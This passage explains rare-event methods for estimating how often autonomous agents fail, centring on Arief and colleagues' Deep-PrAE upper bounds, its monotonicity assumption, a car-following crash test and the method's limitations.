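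Intervals can be too narrow even when the estimates are good. In the one-directional version of this test, 95% intervals from the simplest proposal contained the true value only about 89% of the time at some levels of rarity. Intervals from a proposal covering every region also contained it less often than they should in some cases, down to 86% of the time. The paper recommends using probabilistic efficiency alongside variance-based criteria when finding every region would take too much computation.

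### Upper bounds from the shape of the failure region

Arief and colleagues make a stronger assumption, which lets their method, Deep-PrAE, calculate an upper bound on p that holds even if the initial search missed some failures. The assumption, which they call orthogonal monotonicity, is that if the agent fails in one scenario, it also fails in every scenario that is at least as extreme in all inputs.

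Suppose a test has two inputs, how hard the car ahead brakes and how small the gap to it is. If the agent passes one run with braking of 6 metres per second squared and a gap of 20 metres, the assumption implies that it passes every test with gentler braking and a larger gap. If harder braking has a nominal probability of 0.000004 and a smaller gap 0.000005, p can't exceed their sum, 0.000009. Without the assumption, the same bound would take about 330,000 runs with no failures.

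A real agent would probably fail when both inputs are that extreme, so the tester has to combine passes from many less extreme scenarios. The method works as follows:

1. Run the agent in a first batch of scenarios, chosen with any rare-event method so that many are near the failure boundary.
2. Draw a rectangle from the mildest possible scenario to each pass. Everything outside these rectangles counts as a possible failure.
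3. Train a neural network to separate passes from failures, then shift its threshold until every scenario it labels safe lies inside a rectangle.
4. Find the most likely scenario in each part of the network's failure region, and build a proposal with one bell curve around each.
5. Estimate the probability of the network's failure region by importance sampling.

The network's failure region contains every real failure, so the region's probability is at least p. A poor network makes this bound looser but not invalid. All the expensive runs are in step 1, since step 5 uses only the network's labels. Step 5 still has some random error, so the estimate can fall below p, but it is very unlikely to do so by more than a small percentage.

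The rectangles would give a valid bound without a network, but because their outline is jagged, the proposal would have needed 5,644 bell curves instead of 42 in the car-following test described below.

Arief and colleagues first tested Deep-PrAE on an artificial problem with two inputs and two main failure regions, with failure probabilities as small as 4 in 10²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with a measured error below 5%. Splitting, a relative of subset simulation, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE's bounds were valid in every case, even though it learned from the runs of the faulty cross-entropy search. Using two bell curves fixed the cross-entropy method, but that requires knowing how many regions to look for.

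The extended paper adds a five-dimensional failure region that surrounds the safe scenarios and has a probability of about one in 100 million. Estimates from cross-entropy proposals with 25 to 75 bell curves were again too low while appearing precise, but Arief and colleagues obtained valid upper bounds. For a random walk of ten steps, their bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability. The random error was below 5% with 30,000 runs, compared with 15% for a million plain runs.

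In the car-following test, a simple automated driver follows a car whose speed changes at random every 4 seconds for a minute, which gives 15 inputs. Ten thousand plain Monte Carlo runs produced no crash. Deep-PrAE gave upper and lower bounds on the crash rate, and two other methods gave stable estimates that were probably too low. Checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million took about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo, according to Arief and colleagues.

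The true crash rate is unknown, however, and the evidence for monotonicity is plots of pairs drawn from only 5 of the 15 inputs. The paper describes this test as close to monotone, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

Many agents would violate the assumption more clearly. In the crosswalk test, fast and slow pedestrians can both be dangerous, so passing at a medium speed doesn't show that the agent is safe at slower speeds. Randomness during the run can also cause errors. An agent that fails half the time in some scenario may pass it once by luck, and the method would then mark that scenario and all milder ones as safe.

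The method also requires a nominal distribution with light tails and a known formula. The bound can be very loose when there are many inputs, because the rectangles must closely fill the safe region. One term in the paper's limit on false alarms shrinks roughly as n^(−1/D), where n is the number of runs in the first batch and D is the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, halving that term takes about 33,000 times as many first-batch runs.
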